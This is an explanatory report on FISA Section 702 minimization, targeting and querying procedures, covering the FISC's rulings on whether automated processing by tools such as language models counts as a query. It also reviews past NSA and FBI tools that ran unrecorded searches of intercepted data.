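# Minimization procedures as a model for constraining AI analysis of bulk personal data

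## What minimization procedures are and who must follow them

Minimization procedures are binding rules that limit what U.S. intelligence agencies may collect, keep and share about Americans while spying on foreigners. Congress made such rules a condition of surveillance in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Public debate about them now mostly concerns Section 702 of that act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from U.S. companies without individual warrants. Because some of these foreigners write to Americans, the agencies also collect Americans' messages, which they may keep only if they follow the procedures. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) reviews the procedures every year.

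The rules protect "U.S. persons", a group that includes citizens, lawful permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States, and associations with a substantial number of American members. Citizens remain U.S. persons when they live abroad. A Canadian on a student visa in Ohio is not a U.S. person, although Section 702 bars the agencies from targeting anyone inside the country.

### How Section 702 collection works

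Congress passed FISA after a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, found that the executive branch had for years watched domestic political figures without warrants. The act required the government to show the FISC probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the Bush administration began collecting international communications outside that framework after the September 11, 2001 attacks. After the program came to light in 2005, the administration asked the FISC to authorize it. In May 2007 the court insisted on making the probable-cause finding itself for each target. Officials complained to Congress of an "intelligence gap", and Congress responded with a stopgap law that August and with Section 702 in July 2008.

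Under the 2008 law, the FISC approves a program and leaves the choice of individual targets to the agencies. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court one or more certifications, which name the categories of foreign intelligence the government wants to collect. The court has approved four categories: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the international drug trade. Once the court approves a certification, the two officials can order U.S. phone, email and other communications companies to help with the collection.

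Analysts then choose targets. Each must be a non-U.S. person, reasonably believed to be abroad, who is likely to hold or exchange intelligence in a certified category. Analysts target each person through "selectors", such as a phone number or email address the person uses. Three trained analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic eavesdropping service, review every proposal, but no judge approves individual targets.

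Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023 and 291,824 in 2024, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. A target can be a person, a group or a foreign power. ODNI counts every selector as a separate target until an agency learns that two of them belong to the same user, so the total is more likely to be too high than too low. The parts of FISA that still require an individual finding of probable cause had about 606 targets in 2025, 49 of them U.S. persons. The Section 702 total is almost six hundred times larger, and it is hard to see how a court of eleven judges could examine applications one by one on that scale, so the protection of Americans has to come from the procedures.

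The agencies collect Americans' messages when a target corresponds with them. If a target in Karachi emails a parts supplier in Houston, for example, the email company hands over the exchange, including the supplier's name, address and own words. The agencies call this incidental collection, although it follows directly from collecting all of a target's correspondence. The only kind of message Congress has ruled out altogether is one that mentions a target but is not to or from one, which it did in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) of April 2024.

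Nobody has published a figure for incidental collection. In their public guide, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, the agencies acknowledge that they have been unable to devise an accurate and repeatable estimate, and they add that any method must avoid unduly violating the privacy of the Americans concerned. Counting could itself intrude on privacy, since working out who is American may mean looking more closely at people no analyst is interested in. But without an estimate, Congress and the court have to judge the safeguards without knowing how many people depend on them.

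### The statutory definition

Title 50 of the U.S. Code (2009) defines minimization procedures in section 1801(h). The first part of the definition directs the Attorney General to adopt specific rules that reasonably fit the aim and method of the surveillance in question. The procedures must minimize the acquisition and retention of nonpublic information about U.S. persons who have not consented, and must prohibit its dissemination, which is a stricter requirement. But both duties must be consistent with the country's need to obtain, produce and disseminate foreign intelligence, so an agency may keep and report what an American wrote if it counts as foreign intelligence. The protection Americans get therefore depends heavily on what that term covers.

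Section 1801(e) defines foreign intelligence information and sets a stricter threshold for U.S. persons. Information about a foreigner qualifies if it "relates to" the ability of the United States to protect itself against threats such as attack, terrorism, weapons proliferation and espionage, or to national defense and foreign affairs. Information about a U.S. person qualifies only if it is "necessary to" those ends. In the invented case, the Karachi target's remarks about a business trip might relate to terrorism if the trip is to meet a financier. The Houston supplier's remarks about a divorce would not qualify, even if they were in the same email. The supplier's offer to ship a controlled component probably would.

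The second part of the definition limits when agencies may name U.S. persons. The parallel version for physical searches, published on GovInfo, bars agencies from sharing nonpublic information in a way that identifies a U.S. person, unless the information belongs to the protective category of foreign intelligence, which covers attacks, terrorism and spying. Agencies may still name a person who consents or whose identity readers need to understand the intelligence. Masking, the replacement of a name in a report with a label such as "a U.S. person", comes from this rule. In 2024, RISAA widened the protective category to include the international trade in drugs that drive overdose deaths, so this bar no longer covers reports on that trade, though the "necessary" test still applies to them.

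The third part is an exception for evidence of a crime. An agency may keep information, and share it for law enforcement purposes, if it is evidence that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime, even if it has no intelligence value. According to ODNI, Congress accepted that surveillance would sometimes uncover unrelated crimes and wanted rules for when that happened. The exception covers only evidence an agency already has. Since RISAA, the FBI may not search Section 702 data solely for evidence of a crime, except to meet legal disclosure duties or to deal with a threat to life or of serious bodily harm. Prosecutors may use an American's incidentally collected messages against that person only in cases that involve national security or a few other very serious crimes.

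### Three sets of procedures, four agencies

The agencies work under three separate sets of rules, though people often loosely call all of them "minimization." Later disputes depend on which set applies.

Targeting procedures govern whose communications the government may collect. Under Section 702 (GovInfo text), they must aim to limit collection to people reasonably believed to be abroad and to prevent the intentional collection of messages whose sender and recipients are all known to be in the United States. Analysts must write down the facts behind each targeting decision. Minimization procedures govern the information after collection, including how long an agency may keep it and in what form it may share it. Querying procedures govern searches of information the agency already holds. Congress made them a separate requirement in a 2017 law, which also requires a record of every U.S.-person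 term used in a search. Each search must have a foreign intelligence purpose, be based on specific facts and be reasonably tailored.

In the Houston case, the targeting procedures determine whether the government may collect from the Karachi account. The querying procedures determine whether an analyst may later search for the supplier's address. The minimization procedures govern how long the agency may keep the email and whether it may name the supplier in a report to the White House.

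Four agencies receive raw data, which the official documents call "unminimized": the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), a body under ODNI that analyzes terrorist threats. Each has its own minimization and querying procedures, fitted to its mission, and may search only its own data. Only the NSA and the FBI have targeting procedures, because only they collect the data. Other parts of the government see reports to which an agency has already applied the rules.

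The NSA has the largest store of data, and the other three agencies get a small portion. The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to one of its open, full national security investigations. In 2025, that was about 3 percent of all targets, or somewhat more than 10,000. The FBI has still drawn much of the criticism, and Congress has written many of the special restrictions for it alone. Its searches are more likely to involve Americans because it operates domestically and also enforces criminal law.

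These texts give less protection to people abroad who are not U.S. persons. The "necessary" test, the duty to mask names and the special approvals for searches protect only U.S. persons. But agencies must delete raw data after a set period whatever the nationality of the people in it, and Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, added safeguards for everyone.

### What the court reviews each year

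The FISC consists of eleven federal district judges designated by the Chief Justice. For each certification, the judges check whether the three accompanying sets of procedures comply with FISA and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. They consider the text of the procedures as well as how the agencies have carried them out and are likely to carry them out in the future. Their evidence includes notices of compliance incidents (departures from the procedures), the results of oversight reviews and trends over time. The government must report every incident it identifies, even a search that broke the rules because of a typing error. If the court is not satisfied, it can limit, modify or end the government's authority.

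A recent ruling shows how closely the FISC reviews minimization procedures. In February 2025 it refused the government's first application to use Section 702 against the drug trade. It found the package generally sound, but the NSA's and CIA's minimization and querying procedures did not explicitly require that information about a U.S. person be *necessary* to a foreign intelligence purpose. The statute already contained this test, but the court wanted it in the text that the two agencies would work from. The government amended the procedures, and the court approved them on April 9.

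The judges can check the wording of the procedures more easily than whether agencies follow them. They learn of incidents mainly from the government's reports, so their knowledge is largely limited to mistakes that the agencies notice themselves or that Justice Department and ODNI reviewers find when they examine each agency, at least every two months.

### The law in early December 2026

Section 702 has never been permanent. RISAA extended it to April 20, 2026, and Congress then moved the date to June 12. Shortly before that deadline, the House failed to pass another brief extension (ABC News, *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA*, 2026). Section 702 lapsed on June 12, along with the rest of Title VII of FISA.

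Collection continued after Congress let the statute expire because transition provisions in the 2008 law keep any existing order in force until its own expiry date. Members of Congress and their aides have stated that the FISC approved a one-year certification in March 2026, but the order is unpublished. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that it runs until March 17, 2027, a date cited in the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Until the order expires, Title VII still applies to collection under it and the FISC keeps its oversight powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The minimization and querying procedures therefore still bind the agencies.

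Congress had not restored the authority by early December. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has described a plan to attach renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants a vote before the new Congress begins. He expects "a very different 702" if the matter waits until 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge (2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*) that real change had never felt so close. The reform he and other critics have sought longest is a warrant requirement for searches using Americans' names or addresses.

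In mid-November, House and Senate negotiators had still not settled whether the defense bill would include the renewal. That month, 27 advocacy groups urged congressional leaders in a letter to keep it out (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Dozens of House members from both parties made a similar request in early December (Common Dreams, *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills*, 2026).

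If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to go back to individual court orders under the original part of FISA once the March certification runs out. Minimization would still be required, because every application for such an order must include proposed minimization procedures. In June, two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Surveillance under that order would probably not be subject to the FISC's yearly review.

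### Rules for a person at a keyboard

The texts now in force assume that a person reads the data. The agencies' guide compares a query to looking for a particular email in an inbox. ODNI explains the search standard in terms of "the person conducting the query", who must have the right purpose and facts to back it. ODNI also defines raw data as information about which a determination has not yet been made, which assumes an analyst who opens a message and decides.

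That analyst's limited reading speed was also an unwritten safeguard. People can open only so many messages in a day, so much of a large store may sit unread until the deadline for deleting it. A language model could read the whole store, sort it by person and summarize what each one said before anyone searched for an American by name. The exception for evidence of a crime would also work differently, because Congress wrote it for offenses that analysts find by chance, and software that reads everything would find far more of them.

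Software may also help enforce the rules. The NSA already combines machine learning with human review when it audits searches, and a program can record its own steps more completely than a hurried analyst does. The procedures were written for people typing searches, so how they apply when software does the reading depends first on which of its operations count as searching a message.

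## Deciding which machine operations count as a search

The search rules in Section 702 apply only to a "query", which the statute defines as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" raw data. An analyst who types the Houston supplier's email address into a search box is running one. But long before that, software decodes every message, detects its language, tags it and files it. If each of those steps were a query, each would need a foreign intelligence purpose and specific facts to support it, and no agency could run a database on those terms. If no machine step were ever a query, an agency could let software read and act on everything Americans wrote to foreign targets without the search rules ever applying. In two rulings, in April 2023 and April 2024, the FISC drew the line somewhere between these extremes, and what an agency may do with AI on this data depends mostly on where that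 line is.

### The NSA's definition of processing

The NSA wrote the line into its own rules in 2023. It redefined "processing" in both its minimization and its querying procedures, and then stated in the querying procedures that processing is not a query. A 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, sets out the text. Processing covers any step necessary to make raw data intelligible. It also covers any "machine-initiated action" designed to "identify, curate, label, or organize" the data. An action falls outside the definition if it does either of these things:

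- it "presents information for human inspection";
- it "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention, by means that involve no human inspection.

Software that recognizes the invented email from Karachi to Houston as English, tags it "shipping" and files it under the target's account is processing it. A program that puts the email on an analyst's screen presents it for inspection. A program that adds the supplier to a list of people for border officers to stop makes affirmative use of the email, even if nobody has opened it.

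This wording leaves some cases unclear. The bar on affirmative use covers only software that both produces information and uses it, so a program that draws a conclusion about someone and stores it without using it seems to remain within processing. An operation that falls outside processing is a query only if it uses terms to retrieve raw data. A program that sent an analyst the ten most interesting messages of the day would clearly present information for inspection, but it is not obvious what the search term would be.

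Section 702 has no exception for processing. As the note acknowledges, the NSA's exception could allow intelligence analysis outside the statute's limits. The agency therefore needed the court to agree that its definition was a fair reading of the law.

### Why the court approved it

The court agreed on April 11, 2023, when it approved the certifications described in ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*. The redacted opinion is public under docket number 702(j)-23-01. Its discussion of processing begins around page 38, and the constitutional analysis is on pages 75 and 76.

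*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* reports that the court focused on the word "retrieve". The court treated everything from entering search terms to returning results as a single action, in which retrieval is the essential part. On this reading, software that converts a message into searchable form retrieves nothing, and the message stays inert until someone searches for it. The court also considered the purpose of the search rules, which is to protect Americans' communications against unreasonable intrusion. In its view, intrusion becomes a concern when the system divulges or uses information, but not when it only sorts it.

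The court did not adopt the simpler argument that only a human reader can do harm. It acknowledged that Congress had focused on human inspection, but found that automated analysis "could, without human inspection, significantly disadvantage U.S. persons", for example if an algorithm put an American on a no-fly list. This is why the bar on affirmative use matters so much to the ruling. Software that acts on raw data must meet the same search rules as an analyst.

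The opinion also covers a real NSA system, software that is still classified and automatically extracts smaller datasets from a larger store of raw data. The court held that this software ran no queries, since it neither showed information to anyone nor acted on it, and analysts still had to search the smaller sets under the ordinary rules. The smaller sets were less likely than the full store to contain information about Americans, which gives some support to the court's view that machine handling can protect privacy. If software has already narrowed the data to one procurement network in Pakistan, an analyst who searches it is less likely to come across an unrelated American's emails to some other target.

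On the Fourth Amendment, the court weighed the intrusion against the government's interest in foreign intelligence. It found processing reasonable because the interest was strong and processing was much less intrusive than human review. The note points out that the court did not explain why machine review intrudes less or address how a query run by a machine would affect the balance. These gaps matter more now than they did in 2023. Dividing up a database reveals very little about anyone in it, but a language model can write a paragraph each month on what the supplier told the Karachi target, doing most of what a human reader would do even if nobody sees the paragraph.

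### The CIA's tool

The CIA submitted its own system to the court the following year, and Judge Anthony Trenga approved it on April 4, 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*, the court described a "new capability" that would let the agency's staff go through large amounts of material faster. The government redacted the details. When ODNI (2024) released the opinion that November, it summarized the capability as a more efficient way to process Section 702 information "in a manner that does not involve a query", citing pages 32 to 36 of the opinion.

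*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* gives a fuller account of those pages. The system mines data automatically as soon as the CIA receives it. An analyst must choose to use the system when submitting a search, and it returns only information related to the terms of that search. It never retrieves data unless an analyst has first made a search that complies with the procedures. The court found the system substantially similar to the NSA's processing and considered its effect on privacy minimal.

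The CIA's querying procedures, which dated from September 2019, did not define processing, and the government proposed no change to them in 2024. They therefore did not tell CIA analysts or engineers which machine operations were allowed without a search justification. The court nevertheless applied the reasoning it had developed for the NSA, so the line between searches and other machine operations now rests on the court's reading of what a query is, not only on the NSA's wording. The FBI and NCTC could presumably rely on that reading too. This is somewhat at odds with the drug-trade ruling of 2025, in which the court insisted that the agencies' own text spell out the statutory test.

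The approval was also a prediction, since the court found, according to ODNI's summary, that the CIA was *likely* to implement the capability consistently with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved NSA querying procedures in March 2025 that were identical to ones it had already approved, so the definition of processing had probably not changed by then.

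### What is known about language models on this data

No public document establishes that a language model processes Section 702 data. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers from how the approved tools behave that one probably does.

The inference starts from how search engines work. A traditional engine builds an index in advance that lists the documents containing each term. When a user searches, the engine uses this index to narrow billions of documents to thousands, and a ranking program puts those in order. Newer engines add a second index based on meaning. A language model converts each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It later converts the user's search in the same way, and the engine looks for the documents whose numbers are closest. A search for "machine parts for enrichment" can then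 find an email about "the tubes we discussed".

The CIA's tool seems to work in the same order. It processes data on arrival, does nothing further until an analyst searches, and then returns related material. The note concludes that a search engine with a language model "likely approximates" the tools that the CIA and NSA use. That is plausible, but the order of these steps is weak evidence for it, because a much older kind of program that extracted names and phone numbers on arrival and then waited for a search would follow the same steps. Leaked NSA documents and redacted oversight reports show that the agencies have tools resembling search engines, but not what the new ones contain.

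There is better evidence that defense and intelligence agencies use language models for other work. The Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, contracted with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and the government then cleared Anthropic's Claude models to handle classified information. According to press reports cited in the note, Claude was used in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and in U.S. targeting in Iran. None of this shows whether the agencies use language models on intercepted messages. In April 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union sued under the Freedom of Information Act to learn how the NSA uses AI, complaining that the agency had "left us in the dark", Common Dreams reported. One disclosed use is the NSA's machine learning in audits of searches, which concerns the analysts' behavior more than the messages.

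The NSA's 2023 minimization procedures do not restrict activities "necessary to create, test, or conduct technical maintenance" of systems that process or store Section 702 data. An engineer who tunes a model on real intercepts might claim to be creating a system. It is not publicly known whether the NSA reads the clause that way, and the word "necessary" would limit that reading, since engineers can often build and test on other data.

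### Five operations under the definition

No court has publicly ruled on the five operations below by name. The classifications apply the NSA's definition and the court's reasons for accepting it.

**A semantic index.** Building the store of embeddings just described is processing, because it is a machine-initiated action that organizes the data without showing anything to anyone or triggering any action. The court's remark about turning raw data into "queryable forms" fits it almost exactly. If an analyst then entered a description, such as "American company offering to ship controlled components", and the system found the Houston supplier, that would be a query and would need a justification. But it may not be a *U.S.-person* query, because that category depends on a term that identifies a U.S. person and the analyst has named nobody. NSA lawyers must approve U.S.-person terms in advance,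 so an agency that searched by meaning could reach many Americans without that extra check while still complying with the text.

A relevance ranker, which sorts the results of an analyst's search, is part of that search. The court treats everything from search terms to results as one action, so the ranker needs no separate justification, but the rules still apply to it. If the ranker instead scores every message on arrival and stores the scores, that looks like labeling and would count as processing until a score influenced what someone saw. In technical usage, "retrieval" also refers to the step in which an engine pulls thousands of candidates from its index, but in the legal sense it means what the system finally gives to the person or program that uses the information. The FBI's filtering tools, on which the court ruled in March 2026, raised similar problems, and the Brennan Center's *FISA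 Section 702* (2026) presents that ruling as evidence of continuing FBI violations.

When a language model condenses forty emails that an analyst's search has returned, the summary is part of that search. A model that summarizes every message overnight and stores the results is harder to classify. A tag such as "shipping dispute" fits the verb "label". A paragraph on a supplier's finances, marriage and offer to export a component is closer to an intelligence product. The definition still seems to allow that paragraph as long as no one has read it, because the software has produced information without using it.

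It is also unclear whether a stored summary is still raw data. NCTC's minimization procedures, quoted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's 2025 opinion, define raw information as data in substantially its original format, or data processed "only as necessary" to let someone evaluate it. Read literally, the definition excludes summaries, so someone could argue that searching a collection of them is not searching raw data. That argument should fail, because the court treats "raw" and "unminimized" as the same thing, and nobody has applied the minimization rules to the summary's contents. An agency that stores summaries would do well to state in its procedures that they remain raw.

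A classifier that marks a supplier's account as "possible procurement agent" is labeling it, and this can count as processing while the flag sits in the database. If the flag sends an alert to an analyst, the system has presented information for inspection. If it adds the supplier to a watchlist, the system has made affirmative use of the information, as in the no-fly example. The answer is less clear if the flag moves the supplier's messages to the front of the translation queue, making an analyst more likely to read them next week. Nobody has looked at anything yet, but another program has used the flag for intelligence analysis. On the court's reasoning this should count as affirmative use, though an agency could describe it as organizing a queue.

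One way to fit the alert into the statute is to treat the classifier's criteria as search terms, which would make the classifier a permanent query for people with a certain profile. But a query needs specific facts in advance that suggest it will retrieve foreign intelligence, and this kind of classifier is meant to find people about whom nobody had any facts. So the classifier either fits the definition of a query poorly or, if it is a query, has trouble meeting that standard. An agency could reduce the difficulty by running the classifier only on accounts linked to a particular investigation, where the agency does have facts.

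Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools, to find out who supplies the Karachi target. The agent searches the target's account, finds the Houston address in the results and decides to search for that too. The new search is a query because it retrieves raw data using a term that identifies an American.

The agency might reply that everything the agent does before delivering its answer to a human being is processing. But the agent has used the contents of one message to choose its next search, which is hard to describe as anything other than affirmative use for intelligence analysis. A better reply would rely on the court's idea that everything from terms to results is one action, so that the analyst's request and the forty lookups that followed are a single query with a single justification. But each lookup has its own terms and results,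 and the request could not have contained any facts about the Houston supplier, because nobody had heard of him when the analyst made it.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* goes further and concludes that current AI probably cannot run compliant queries, because the justification must come before the search and a model would need access to the protected database to produce one. That seems too strong. Analysts often justify one search with the results of an earlier, lawful one, and an agent could do the same. A language model can also write a factual justification quickly and fluently, but that raises a different problem, because the justification may be wrong. The note also reads the two rulings as effectively prohibiting fully automated queries, so that a human analyst must run each one, but it traces that prohibition to the same need for advance justification. If agents can meet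 that need, the case for the prohibition weakens, and the question becomes which person is responsible for the reasons an agent gives.

### Whether privacy depends on someone looking

The court's line depends on the idea, which many legal scholars support, that a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy by itself. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* collects several versions of it. Matthew Tokson wrote in 2011 that all privacy violations involve exposure to another person, who can judge us. Bruce Boyden wrote in 2012 that a computer is a tool humans use to spy on other humans. Judge Richard Posner made the same argument in a 2005 newspaper article.

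The law professor Orin Kerr applied the idea to searches of digital data in a 2026 article. He reads Supreme Court precedent to mean that a Fourth Amendment search happens when protected information is exposed to human observation. He argues that courts should look at the whole process, from the query through the scan to the output, and ask which facts the output reveals. If a scan of a million emails returns one of them, the analysis depends mostly on what that email reveals. But Kerr excludes AI-based queries from his argument because it is so difficult to explain how the models reach their results.

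The note extends the argument to them. It proposes that courts first ask whether a system, by its own action, makes protected information *observable*, which it defines broadly enough to include anything a person could perceive, know about or interact with. Information is inert while it stays inside the system, however much the software has done to it. Once it leaves, the step that released it deserves legal scrutiny. The no-fly list is not a problem for this version of the theory, because people can observe the listing even if nobody has seen the emails behind it. Courts also don't have to understand the inside of the model, since they can examine its inputs and outputs.

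This has practical advantages. An agency can log what leaves a system, and an inspector can check the log. Nobody could review a justification for every operation software performs on hundreds of millions of messages. Requiring one would probably produce automatic, meaningless justifications, which would weaken the requirement where it matters.

The main objection is that scores and profiles shape decisions before anything leaves the system. Suppose an analyst with a foreign intelligence purpose and good facts searches for the Karachi target and gets 500 results. An email from the Houston supplier comes first because a classifier has rated the supplier a likely smuggler. The email in which the supplier refuses to ship the component is number 430, and the analyst, who has an hour, never reaches it. The analyst saw only what the search returned and followed every rule, but nobody had to justify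 the score, which affected the supplier more than any other judgment in the process.

A defender of the note's theory could answer that the score became observable through the order of the results, and that the law should examine it at that point. That is fair, but the query rules cover the analyst's terms and reasons, not how the ranking was produced. And if every score that affects what an analyst sees is observable, nearly all processing eventually becomes observable, since agencies index and sort data in order to affect what analysts see. The theory can identify when scrutiny should begin, but it does much less to settle what that scrutiny should cover.

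Emily Berman, whom the note cites in support, argued in 2017 that government handling of stored data becomes a problem when it singles out an individual for scrutiny. That test is useful, but it may not support the note's conclusion. A score attached to a person singles that person out, even if their name has not yet appeared on a screen, whereas a score attached to a message ("probably about shipping") does not. It would be reasonable to treat ordinary ranking and indexing as processing, as the court has, and to treat any stored conclusion about an identifiable American as a use of that person's information that requires a recorded reason. The NSA's definition instead depends on whether information reaches a human being or triggers an action, so it can miss a profile that exists for years without doing either.

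Whether a machine operation counts as a search would matter more if courts or Congress made queries harder to run. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that each search for an American's communications in Section 702 data must be reasonable in its own right under the Fourth Amendment. The court was concerned partly about scale, citing an estimate that the program collected almost 250 million emails a year by 2011. It warned that if domestic law enforcement had access to such a store on request, the program "begins to look more like a dragnet". The trial court held in February 2025 that the government needs a warrant for some of these searches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The FISC disagrees, reasoning that the targeting, minimization and querying procedures together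 make the searches reasonable.

The appeals court's reasoning covered queries but not automated processing. If queries require a warrant, an agency will have a much stronger reason to do its analysis during processing. An analyst would need a warrant to search for the Houston supplier by name, but the agency could, without one, use a program to profile everyone who had ever written to the Karachi target, including the supplier.

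## Automated tools that ran unrecorded searches

Four disputes since 2009 have concerned whether an automated feature was conducting searches. They involve an alert list of phone numbers at the NSA, a filter menu at the FBI, an NSA system that reuses identifiers from another program and, since March 2026, filtering tools at several agencies. As far as the public record shows, the agencies had applied the search rules where an analyst types a term, while another part of the software retrieved the same kind of information without a justification and often without a record.

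### The NSA's alert list

In 2006 the FISC allowed the NSA to collect call records in bulk from American phone companies, under a different part of FISA from Section 702. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Because most of the calls were Americans', the court let the NSA search the records only with a phone number for which it had a "reasonable articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups.

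The NSA also kept a list of foreign and domestic numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared new call records with this list and alerted staff to matches. Judge Reggie Walton noted in his order of March 2, 2009 that only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list, about 11 percent, met the suspicion test as of January 15.

The comparisons began in the earliest days of the program and continued for more than two and a half years. Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division, which represents the agencies before the court, came across the problem when the list came up at an NSA briefing on the call records, according to the Justice Department's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009). They emailed the NSA the same day to check that they had understood how the list worked. The NSA replied after some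 investigation, and the court received its first notice on January 15. The Justice Department conceded that the NSA had described the list to the court inaccurately. The practice also contradicted several officials' sworn statements to the court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things*.

The NSA explained that it had thought the suspicion test applied only to "archived" records, meaning those already in the database that analysts searched, and not to records still arriving. Walton found this hard to believe, since the court had no reason to make a central safeguard depend on whether the NSA had added a record to the database yet. He concluded that the safeguard had never worked effectively.

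The agency had the information it needed to follow the rule. It kept a table of its suspicion decisions, which in January 2009 contained about 27,000 approved identifiers and 63,000 unapproved ones. Its engineers could have used that table to remove the unapproved identifiers from the alert list.

The NSA stopped the comparisons, began a full review of the program, and had found further violations by late February. In March, Walton barred the agency from searching the call records without the court's approval in each case, except to meet an imminent threat to life. That restriction lasted until September. The court has not publicly imposed one as severe in the later disputes.

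### The FBI's participants filter

The FBI's main system for FISA data had a menu for narrowing search results. After a search, an agent could open a list of "participants", the people in contact with the targeted accounts, and see how many times each one appeared in the results. Choosing a participant brought up that person's messages.

Suppose an agent searches for the Karachi target's account. The target is a foreigner abroad, so the agent needs no written justification or prior approval. The menu shows that the Houston supplier appears forty times, and one click brings up their messages to each other. If the agent had typed the supplier's address into the search box instead, the rules in force since April 2024 would have required a written statement of facts and approval from a supervisor or lawyer.

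The filter went into use in 2014, four years before Congress required querying procedures. Justice Department reviewers noticed it during a visit to an FBI field office in August 2024, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, lacked a quorum, so its staff issued the report without a vote. By mid-September the government was investigating whether the filter ran queries, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered further reports on the investigation.

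The department answered on February 7, 2025, that when an agent selected a participant, the system ran a new query of raw data using that person's account as the search term, rather than simply sorting the earlier results. The FBI switched the filter off that month, after more than ten years of use.

The filter kept no count of its uses, so nobody can say how often agents had used it. Agents did not have to give a justification or get approval. The department told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that it had no historical data to judge whether these queries had followed the rules.

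The board's staff think the privacy risk was probably minimal, because the filter almost always returned messages that the first search had already found. The Justice Department similarly reasoned that if the first search was proper, most of the narrower ones probably were too, though not necessarily all. According to the department's Office of the Inspector General, which reviewed the FBI's searches in October 2025, the department found no affirmative evidence that agents used the filter for improper searches about Americans. This finding is only weakly reassuring, because an investigation without logs has little chance of finding such a search.

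The overlap between the two sets of results also matters less than the staff suggest. The FISC has explained that searches for Americans get special rules because they usually reflect interest in a particular American, who was never a target, and intrude further on that person's privacy. If the Karachi target exchanged 5,000 messages with 300 people, an agent might never notice the 40 with the supplier. The filter turns a search about the target into a search about the supplier, even though it gives the agent no new messages.

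The missing records also distort the official statistics. The FBI reported 57,094 U.S.-person queries in the year to November 2023 and 5,518 in the following year. Neither total includes uses of the filter, which was running throughout both years. The board's staff interpret the decline since 2023 as a sign that the reforms deter unnecessary searches, but the Brennan Center calls the true figure for 2024 "likely unknowable".

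After April 2024, agents also had a reason to prefer the menu, because it took one click while a typed search required a form and someone's approval. No public evidence shows that agents switched for that reason, but no records exist that could rule it out.

The FBI later rebuilt the filter so that each use brings up the standard prompts and counts as a query. The Justice Department approved the new version, and the FBI turned it on in 2025. The reported total for that year rose to 7,413. Part of the increase may come from searches made with the filter, which the FBI had not counted before.

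The same system had standing alerts that labeled messages automatically and may have run queries in the process. The FBI switched off one of them, "Mark Empty Products", in October 2024.

### Identifiers approved for another program

The NSA also collects communications under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order that governs much of the intelligence gathering FISA does not cover. No court approves this collection. Analysts choose which phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers to target, as they do under Section 702.

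One NSA system, whose name the government has redacted, lets analysts automatically search Section 702 data for identifiers that the NSA approved for collection under the executive order. Section 702 data falls under stricter rules, but nobody confirms that these queries meet the three-part query standard.

The executive order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, covering information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organizations and persons. A Turkish shipping executive's plan to change jobs fits the order's definition because it is an activity of a foreign person. It would meet FISA's definition only if it related to a threat such as terrorism or to U.S. defense, security or foreign affairs.

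By September 2024 the FISC had asked for reports on the system and found the government's response "insufficient". The court said that if the investigation was still open on October 1, the government must address whether the NSA could suspend these searches. The government replied that it was still comparing the two definitions and that a suspension "would significantly degrade" the NSA's ability to produce complete intelligence reports.

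In late December the government filed what it called a final notice, which concluded that the searches complied with the rules. The government admitted that the order's definition was broader, but argued that the two definitions match in practice because other executive branch policies restrict what the NSA may collect under the order. The Justice Department and ODNI reached this view by reviewing the policy documents and getting more information from the NSA.

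In March 2025 the court held that the government had not fully supported its conclusion. The government had addressed only one part of the query standard, the foreign intelligence purpose. It had not explained how a policy on collection could supply the specific facts behind a particular search or ensure that the search was reasonably tailored. The court ordered the government to address all three parts by May 1, 2025.

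It also asked whether an American's identifier could end up among the search terms. That would be a serious failure, because NSA lawyers must first approve any content search that uses one.

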